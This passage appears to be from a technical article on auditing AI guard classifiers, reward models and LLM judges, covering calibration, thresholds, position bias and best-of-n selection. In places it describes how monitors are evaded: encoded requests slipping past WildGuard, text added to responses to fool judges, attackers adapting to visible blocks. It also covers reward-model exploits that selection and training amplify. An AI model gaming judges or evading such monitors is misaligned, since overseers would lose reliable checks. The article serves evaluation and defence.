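| | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

On text, WildGuard's J is 0.87 if the harmless cases are ordinary and 0.22 if they look suspicious. Llama Guard 3 misses 19 more of the harmful requests than WildGuard, but its J falls only from 0.80 to 0.71 with the same change. Which guard looks better therefore depends on the choice of harmless cases.

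### Misses that the flag rate doesn't show

In the image rows, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 blocked none of the 300 inputs. Their false-positive rate of 0% and miss rate of 100% together show that they gave every input the same verdict. The false-positive rate alone would look perfect, and the miss rate alone would suggest that they are bad at recognizing harm in images. Because the verdict never varies, J, discrimination and resolution are all zero, and the share of harmful cases among passed inputs equals the base rate.

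These two guards accept only text, and the test software dropped the image before calling them. Neither recalibration nor a lower threshold can fix that. GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts images, separated harmful from harmless about equally well in both forms. If a fifth of harmful requests arrived as images, a text guard with a sensitivity of 76% on text would catch only 61% of them overall.

An audit that counts only final refusals can miss such a gap. With a text-only guard and InternVL3 as the guarded model, the system refused 91 of the 100 harmful images, but InternVL3 itself made all 91 refusals. Pixtral, another model, refused much less, and harmful image requests to it succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with the text guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. An audit of a guard should therefore record which component made each refusal.

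The test must also give the guard the same input it would receive in use. When WildGuard received requests disguised by an encoding, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100. It blocked 98 when the evaluators gave it the unencoded requests, which a deployed guard would not receive.

Coverage gaps also occur in practice. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The classifiers' sensitivity over those exchanges was zero, regardless of their benchmark results.

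**Writing style.** A classifier can also receive everything and still miss more when the writing changes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. A human annotator confirmed that the labels still applied, with at least 99% agreement. Bullet points made little difference, but a storytelling style changed the error rates of all four judges:

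| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, storytelling | False positives, original | False positives, storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The first three judges flagged fewer responses in both classes, which looks partly like a threshold shift. Under the equal-variance signal detection model, ShieldGemma's d′ barely changes (1.28 to 1.23), while the HarmBench classifier's falls from 1.95 to 1.44 (calculated here). These estimates are rough because each class has only 50 responses.

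When harm is rare, a team that checks only flagged responses would mistake this change for an improvement. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful and all responses switch to the storytelling style. The HarmBench classifier would miss three times as many violations, but its precision would rise slightly, from 0.40% to 0.46%, because false alarms would also become rarer (calculated here). Reviewers would read fewer flags and find a larger share of them justified. The team would find the extra misses only by labeling a random sample of the passed responses and weighting the labels as described earlier.

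Eiras and colleagues also added text to the responses to deceive the judges. One kind of addition made WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, pass all 100.

### Calibration of guard models

Many guard models also produce a probability. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks and measured the expected calibration error of their confidence in the chosen label. Even the lowest average errors were high, at 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Several guards gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%, which their accuracy didn't justify.

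Calibration also depended on which model's responses a guard was classifying. Llama-Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. Temperature scaling improved calibration on responses, but contextual calibration worked better on prompts. Contextual calibration estimates a guard's overall bias toward one label and subtracts it, so it doesn't need labelled cases.

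On prompts from jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%. Overconfidence can't be the main cause of that calibration error, because an F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the labels were wrong. In a bin where confidence exceeds accuracy, the gap can't be larger than the bin's error rate, so overconfidence can contribute at most 13.4 points. At least 21.5 points must come from bins in which WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied (derived here). Either it was unsure about many prompts that it labelled correctly, or the two figures don't come from the same calculation.

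**Test sets with only harmful cases.** HarmBench's own prompts are all harmful requests, so the base rate b is 1. Uncertainty, b(1 − b), is therefore zero, and so is resolution, because every group of cases has an outcome frequency of 1. The Brier score then equals the reliability term, the average of (1 − f)², and the calibration error for the probability of harm is 1 minus the average f. A program that gives every case a harm probability of 1 gets a perfect result on both measures.

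On such a set, calibration error mostly measures how readily a guard says "harmful". If the scores are close to 0 or 1, it roughly equals the miss rate, and this also holds for the version that Liu and colleagues used. Their results for two guards show how misleading it can be:

| Calibration error | HarmBench prompts (all harmful) | OpenAI Moderation prompts (mixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 68.1% | 9.0% |
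| WildGuard | 6.3% | 33.8% |

WildGuard looks far better calibrated than Llama-Guard on one set and far worse on the other. We would expect this if WildGuard flags much more readily, though the two may also define harm differently. Averaging the two columns, as a benchmark summary does, mixes a measure of calibration with something close to a miss rate.

Liu and colleagues urged developers to report calibration when they release guard models. *HaloGuard 1.0*, from July 2026, lists precision, recall, F1, false-positive rate and miss rate as its measures, none of which shows whether a stated probability is right.

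A classifier that is well calibrated on a benchmark becomes miscalibrated when the base rate changes. Suppose half of a benchmark's texts are harmful, and 90% of those that score 0.9 are harmful, which means odds of 9 to 1. If only one text in 1,000 is harmful in deployment, and the scores of harmful and harmless texts are each distributed as before, the odds become 9 × 1/999, so a text that scores 0.9 has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful.

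### Setting the threshold

Suppose a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, and a text has probability p of being harmful. Passing it has an expected cost of p × k, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper if

p > 1 / (1 + k)

The probability has to reflect the base rate of harm in the traffic being audited. The text with a 0.9% chance of harm is worth flagging only if a miss is more than 111 times as bad as a false alarm. An auditor who forgot to convert the score and used 0.9 as the probability would flag the text even if a false alarm were several times as bad as a miss.

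An auditor without usable probabilities can compare two settings using the break-even ratio derived earlier. Auto mode's second stage lowers the false-positive rate by 8.1 percentage points and raises the miss rate by 10.4 percentage points. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, blocking everything the first stage flags is better than also running the second stage only if a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a needless block. If one in 10,000 is overeager, the ratio rises to about 7,800 (both calculated here, leaving out the cost of running the second stage).

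Developers often set a cap on false positives instead. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while raising the false positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points, with looser caps of 5% on two other sets. A cap is easy to check, but it implies an unstated judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Suppose that relaxing a cap from 0.5% to 1% would raise sensitivity by two percentage points, and that one message in 10,000 is harmful. Each extra catch would then bring about 2,500 more false alarms. A developer who keeps the tighter cap is treating a miss as less than 2,500 times as bad as a false alarm, and should say whether they believe that.

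Review capacity can also set the threshold. If a team can read 2,000 of a million daily messages, it can flag the 0.2% with the highest scores, which requires no labels. The implied value of k is still worth computing, because it may show that the team needs more reviewers.

The consequences of an error depend on what a flag does. A flag that sends a message to a reviewer takes a minute of work, while one that blocks a message denies a user their answer, so a system that does both needs two thresholds. The action can also change the sensitivity. When self-assessment blocked attacks in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, 凤凰网 reports, because attackers can learn from a visible block what to change before they try again. Anthropic instead uses the flags for background monitoring, where attackers can't see them. A sensitivity measured on a fixed set of attacks doesn't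 account for attackers adapting to blocks.

### What an audit report should contain

Readers can apply an audit to their own base rate and costs if the report includes the following:

- **The definition of harm.** Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes malicious requests and also innocent ones where a bad answer could hurt someone, such as a question about a drug dose. A classifier audited on the first kind may be useless for the second.
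- **The exact system.** This means the version, the instructions, the threshold and the action that follows a flag.
- **Coverage.** The report should give the share of traffic that reaches the classifier, and list the languages, file types and groups of users that bypass it.
- **Raw counts for each possible output.** Refusals by the guarded model should have their own row. For sampled cases, the counts need their sampling weights.
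- **The source of the labels.** If another model supplied them, the report should say how often people agreed with it.
- **Sensitivity for each kind of attack and style of writing**, with the number of harmful cases and an interval. Nine misses out of 52 and 57 out of 1,000 deserve different levels of trust.
- **False-positive rates for each kind of harmless text**, including specialist text that resembles the forbidden material.
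- **The flag rate on real traffic and the precision of a random sample of those flags.** With the results from a random sample of unflagged cases, these give the base rate.
- **Reliability and resolution, if the classifier outputs probabilities.** The report should state the base rate of the test set and leave out sets that contain only one class.
- **The assumed cost ratio**, and the range of base rates and costs over which the chosen threshold remains the best one.

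## Auditing reward models and judges that choose between responses

The auditor of a safety classifier rarely knows the base rate of harm. If a system chooses the better of two responses, the auditor can randomize their order, which sets the base rate of the first response being better at 50%. Developers use such systems to rank models, to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, and to train models. A judge can be good enough to rank models but nearly useless for picking the best answer to a prompt.

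### From scores to preference probabilities

A reward model scores each response separately. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two scores into a forecast of which response people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of A − score of B

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers train many reward models by adjusting the scores until these probabilities fit a large collection of human choices.

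The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. Because the two responses in a training pair usually answer the same prompt, training doesn't determine the average score for each prompt. A response that scores 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. An audit table for a reward model should therefore consist of pairs of responses. The verdict f is the model's probability that people prefer the first response, and the outcome x is 1 if they do.

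The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to more than two responses. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% of being the best.

### Random order and position bias

When the responses are in random order, the base rate is 0.5 and the uncertainty term is 0.25. If the system also treats both positions alike, swapping the responses turns a forecast of 0.8 into 0.2. Forecasts of 0.8 are then as common when the first response is better as forecasts of 0.2 are when the second is, and the likelihoods p(f | x = 1) and p(f | x = 0) are mirror images around f = 0.5.

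Accuracy is much more informative here than it was for Judges A and B. For a system that gives only its choices, accuracy determines the whole two-by-two table. Sensitivity and specificity both equal the accuracy, and Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1. A program that always chooses the first response is right only half the time.

Reward models usually have this symmetry because they score each response without seeing the other, but language-model judges often lack it. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports that reward models made the same choice in both orders 99% to 100% of the time on the benchmark JudgeBench, while the language-model judges did so 40% (JudgeLM-7B) to 85% (o1-preview) of the time. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that three judges chose the first response 61% to 66% of the time, and that swapping the responses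 reversed 30% to 36% of their decisive verdicts.

Suppose the better response comes first in half of the pairs, and a judge chooses the first response 63% of the time and is right on 70% of pairs. It must then be right on 83% of the pairs whose first response is better and on 57% of the others. If the audit file always listed the better response first, the judge's accuracy would appear to be 83%. Random order gives the correct average of 70%, but the judge is still right only 66% of the time when it chooses the first response, compared with 77% when it chooses the second.

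Running the judge in both orders and averaging the two score gaps cancels any constant bonus for the first position, which restores the symmetry. Kargi and Salinas do this, and count the pair as a tie if the preferred response changes with the order. An auditor should report how often that happens, because many such ties mean that position determines much of the judge's output.

### Two models with the same accuracy

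Accuracy does not measure how well a model's probabilities distinguish its doubtful choices from its reliable ones. Suppose Model 1 always gives its preferred response a probability of 95% and is right 75% of the time. Model 2 gives its preferred response 95% on half of the pairs, where it is right 95% of the time, and 55% on the rest, where it is right 55% of the time. Its accuracy is also 75%.

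| | Model 1 | Model 1, recalibrated to 75% | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Reliability term | 0.0400 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1025 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Brier score | 0.2275 | 0.1875 | 0.1475 |

Recalibration removes half of Model 1's disadvantage, and the other half is a difference in refinement. Anyone with Model 2's forecasts could reproduce those of the recalibrated Model 1 by stating 75% for every preferred response, but nobody could recover Model 2's forecasts from Model 1's. Model 2 is therefore better for every use, whereas Judges A and B have no such clear order.

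The difference matters in practice if people can check half of the pairs. With Model 2, they would check the pairs at 55%, and 5% of the unchecked choices would be wrong. Model 1's forecasts don't show which pairs to check, so 25% of its unchecked choices would be wrong.

As with Judges A and B, discrimination is higher for the system whose verdicts vary more. It is 0.051 for Model 1 and 0.042 for Model 2, but recalibrating Model 1 lowers its discrimination to 0.016.

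### Calibration against human and benchmark labels

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. They turned each model's four scores into Plackett–Luce probabilities, pooled them across prompts, and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) with ten bins. They left out a category of prompts with several correct answers, and two models whose training method produces scores that don't fit the Plackett–Luce formula.

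Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, with some exceptions. The association was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for math and following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that quality varies gradually in the first two categories, so a model's confidence can vary with it, whereas one small mistake can make a math answer wrong.

Part of the association may result from how ECE is calculated. If a reward model's score gaps are so large that every probability is close to 0 or 1, its ECE is about half its error rate (derived here for four responses), so among such models the more accurate one has the lower ECE. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant changes its ECE but not its accuracy. Fitting one such constant for each model before comparing them would show how much of the association remains.

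A model that is calibrated on one kind of choice may not be calibrated on another. In one of the paper's examples, people are equally likely to rank three responses in any order. A model gives a probability of 1/3 to the order 1-2-3, 1/3 to 3-2-1, and 1/12 to each of the other four orders. It correctly gives each response a 50% chance of ranking above any other. But it gives response 2 a one-in-six chance of being the best, when the true chance is one in three. A reward model that uses one score per response couldn't make this forecast, though Thies and colleagues prove that even for such models, calibrated pairs don't guarantee calibrated rankings. An auditor should therefore test the kind of choice the system will make in use.

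Judges that grade on a rubric need a fitted function to convert score gaps into probabilities. Kargi and Salinas had eight open-weight judges each compare about 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, covering 55 models. The judges rated both responses from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as helpfulness and factuality. The researchers averaged the six score differences, multiplied the average by a constant β, and used the result as the gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. They fitted β to human votes, leaving out votes on the model under test.

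The fitted values of β lay between 0.36 and 0.60, so the judges' raw gaps implied too much confidence. With β at 0.5, a three-point gap means an 82% chance that people agree with the judge, compared with 95% if β were 1. For the judge Qwen3-32B, fitting β lowered the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. Agreement still rose with the gap. Among pairs where both the judge and the person picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time when the gap was small and 85% when it exceeded four points. These probabilities exclude ties, which made up about 40% of the human votes.

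One judge, Qwen3.5-27B, had an ECE of 0.10 after fitting and was overconfident by about ten points in every bin. This is odd, because fitting β balances overconfidence at some gaps against underconfidence at others. The paper also gives two figures for how often this judge agreed with people, 74.5% and 60.8%, so one of the calculations probably contains an error.

Kargi and Salinas then used the verdicts to rate the 55 models on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning a comparison. They compared the results with ratings from human votes. Averaged over the eight judges, the ratings were off by 45.9 points when computed from bare wins, losses and ties, and by 17.9 points when computed from calibrated probabilities. The order of the models barely changed, because the bare verdicts had mostly spread the ratings too far apart, placing weak models too low and strong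 ones too high.

Calibration seems to explain nearly all of this improvement, and refinement very little. Replacing every win with a flat 75%, regardless of the gap, gave an error of 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the calibrated gaps in the same test. The 75% figure was chosen after the results were known, which favors it. But the finding makes sense, because a rating averages over hundreds of pairs, so it hardly matters which wins were narrow. For ranking models, the recalibrated Model 1 might do about as well as Model 2.

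### Panels of judges

A team with several judges has to decide whether to drop the weak ones. In theory, an extra judge can't hurt a well-calibrated panel, because whoever combines the panel's votes can ignore its vote. Even a judge that is right on 30% of pairs is useful, since reversing its choices makes it right on 70%. Li proves both points for the ideal case in which the judges' error rates are known.

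Anyone combining judges has to estimate how much weight each one deserves, and judges share mistakes. If two independent judges are each right 70% of the time and agree, the chance that they are right is 84%. If the second judge is a copy of the first, that chance is still 70%. On JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs with objectively correct answers, Li combined 38 judges as if they were independent. The panel was right on 73.9% of pairs, but it was so overconfident that its log loss was 1.22, worse than the 0.69 for stating 50% every time. The three most accurate judges, combined in the same way, were right on 80.3% of pairs and had a log loss of 0.50.

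The comparison reversed after recalibration. Li used half of the pairs to fit the judges' weights and a three-parameter calibration map, tested on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits:

| Benchmark | Pairs | Judges | Log loss, five most accurate | Log loss, full panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 350 | 38 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 104 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
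| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 174 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The full panel also beat the top three on every benchmark and the top ten on all but LLMBar. Li concludes that teams shouldn't discard judges for low accuracy alone.

These losses look implausibly low. A log loss of 0.016 means that the panel typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%, and the paper reports accuracies above 99% after calibration. Recalibration mostly preserves the order of the forecasts, and the best threshold in a balanced, symmetric set is already 50%, so recalibration shouldn't be able to raise the panel's accuracy from 74% of pairs to nearly all of them.

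The results for Platt scaling, which has two parameters instead of three, support the same conclusion. Its log loss on JudgeBench stayed at 1.23 no matter how many labels it had. A working fit could have reached about 0.69 just by assigning a probability of 50% every time.

Both oddities would make sense if nearly every pair had an outcome of 1, for instance because 1 stood for the response that the benchmark prefers. The base rate would then be close to 1 instead of 0.5. A calibration map could get a tiny loss by always outputting a probability near 1, as on the all-harmful test sets in the previous section, and standard software can't fit Platt scaling to a single class. This explanation is an inference from the published figures. But the comparison provides little evidence for keeping weak judges unless a rerun with a confirmed base rate of 50% gives similar results.

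Better evidence supports combining a panel's probabilities rather than its votes. Kargi and Salinas combined their eight judges on 18,158 pairs that all of them judged. Averaging the calibrated probabilities gave a rating error of 15.9 Elo points, compared with 43.7 for averaging the votes and 18.5 for a typical single judge with calibrated probabilities. The panel's gain over a single judge is small, and it costs eight times as much. In the main experiment, which used more pairs, the best single judge had an error of 13.6.

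### Choosing among several responses to one prompt

In best-of-n selection, a system writes n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The judge has to tell apart responses to the same prompt, and its correlation with true quality across all prompts can be high even if it can't. Suppose two responses to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two responses to a hard prompt have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3. Its scores correlate at 0.95 with the true qualities, but it picks the worse response for both prompts.

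*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a 0–100 scale. The responses came from Llama models of similar quality. The outcomes were reference scores from an earlier data release, and the paper describes them as proxies for true quality.

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the response's deviation from that average. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's. Only the deviations determine which response to a prompt scores higher, and the judge's deviations had a correlation of only 0.27 with the reference deviations.

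The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between the prompt averages and the correlation between the deviations. The second correlation has a weight of √(0.19 × 0.26), or 0.22, so it contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge whose deviations were pure noise would still have an overall correlation of 0.41 (both calculated here).

To measure what this means for selection, Landesberg computed how much of the possible gain the judge captured:

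captured gain = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best responses − quality of random picks)

The result was 21.0%, with an interval of 18.9% to 23.3%. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

There is a simple benchmark for this number. If the deviations of judge and reference follow a joint normal distribution, the captured gain equals the within-prompt correlation, whatever the number of responses (derived here). A response that scores two standard deviations above its prompt's average then has an expected quality of 2r standard deviations above average, where r is that correlation. Results for five other judges on 500 of the prompts come close to this rule:

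| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recalibrating scores with an increasing function doesn't change which response scores highest. On these five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and left the captured gain almost unchanged.

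GPT-5's captured gain of 21% is below the 27% that the rule predicts, probably in part because of ties. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of same-prompt pairs. According to Landesberg, at least two responses shared the top score for 99% of prompts, so the final choice was nearly always partly random.

To find out whether the judge couldn't see the differences or merely didn't record them, Landesberg ran GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs in two ways. It either scored each response separately or saw both and said which was better:

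| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with reference when neither tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Captured gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, the judge's separate scores tied although the reference scores differed. When comparing the responses directly, the judge chose a side in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect many differences that its separate scores didn't reflect. The captured gains are somewhat inflated, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad response that almost any judge would reject.

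The advantage of direct comparison disappeared when the judge had to choose among four responses by comparing every pair. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible gain by comparing pairs and 26.2% by scoring each response separately. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 68.6% and 79.8%, respectively. Comparing pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% with separate scores is so far above the 21.0% in the main study that the two tests must differ in more than size. An auditor should test both methods on the selection task.

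In the earlier example, Model 2 was useful because it showed which choices needed checking. With GPT-5, the gap between the two highest scores couldn't show this because it was nearly always zero. On 500 prompts, Landesberg also asked the judge for a 95% interval around each score, and simulated replacing its choice with the best response on a quarter of the prompts. Picking the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible improvement over picking at random, while picking those with the smallest score gaps captured 5%. The intervals were too narrow, with 74% coverage, but were still useful for comparing prompts.

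### Selecting and training on high scores

Selecting responses by score changes p(f), the distribution of scores. Suppose a system writes 100 responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If all responses are random draws from the same distribution, 63% of those it keeps will come from the top 1% of scores. An audit set of 500 random labeled responses has about five in that range (both figures calculated here), and the auditor has only those labels to estimate p(x | f) for most of the selected responses.

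Selecting the highest-scoring response can also make rare errors common. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and outscores every response that doesn't. An audit of 500 random responses would have a 61% chance of including no exploits. Choosing the highest-scoring response would select an exploit about 0.4% of the time from four responses and 63% of the time from 1,000.

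Training on scores can do more damage than selecting by them. Selecting from a fixed pool by score alone leaves p(x | f) unchanged, as in the earlier example of filtering by verdict, though the auditor may know little about it at high scores. Training teaches a model to write new kinds of responses that score high, and p(x | f) may be different for these. Length is one likely reason. When their scores for two responses were nearly tied, the judges in Kargi and Salinas preferred the longer one 55% to 81% of the time, depending on the judge. A model trained on the scores of the judge at the upper end of that range could learn to write longer answers without making them better.

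Recent results suggest that judges do worse when all the candidates are good, a situation that selection and training create. Kargi and Salinas found a median score gap of 1.54 points between responses from the strongest and weakest quarters of models, but 0.61 between those from two models in the strongest quarter. With β at 0.5, these gaps correspond to probabilities of 68% and 58% (calculated here). An audit on pairs of strong and weak responses would therefore contain many more confident forecasts than the judge could justify when both responses are strong.

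In Landesberg's study, adding the deliberately bad response to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the good responses apart. In a test of 24 prompts where one model wrote all four responses, as in ordinary best-of-n selection, GPT-4.1-mini captured only 2.2% of the possible gain despite an overall correlation of 0.70. With so few prompts, the exact figure is unreliable.

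Newer models can also make an audit's error estimates out of date. Kargi and Salinas built intervals meant to contain a model's human rating 90% of the time. On a collection with newer models, the intervals contained the rating 71.2% of the time. Recomputing their width with new human votes raised this to 94.0%. The old values of β worked almost as well as new ones, so in this case the map from gaps to probabilities needed updating less than the estimate of its errors did.

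None of these studies trained a model on the judge's scores, so they don't measure how much training changes p(x | f). A developer can measure this by treating the rise in score as a forecast. If a model's answers score three points higher than its old answers to the same prompts, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the new ones about 95% of the time. If people prefer them only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.4 points, most of the rise in score isn't a rise in quality. With 200 fresh comparisons, the margin of error on that 60% would be about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the problem. Repeating the test during training would show roughly when the scores stopped tracking what people prefer.
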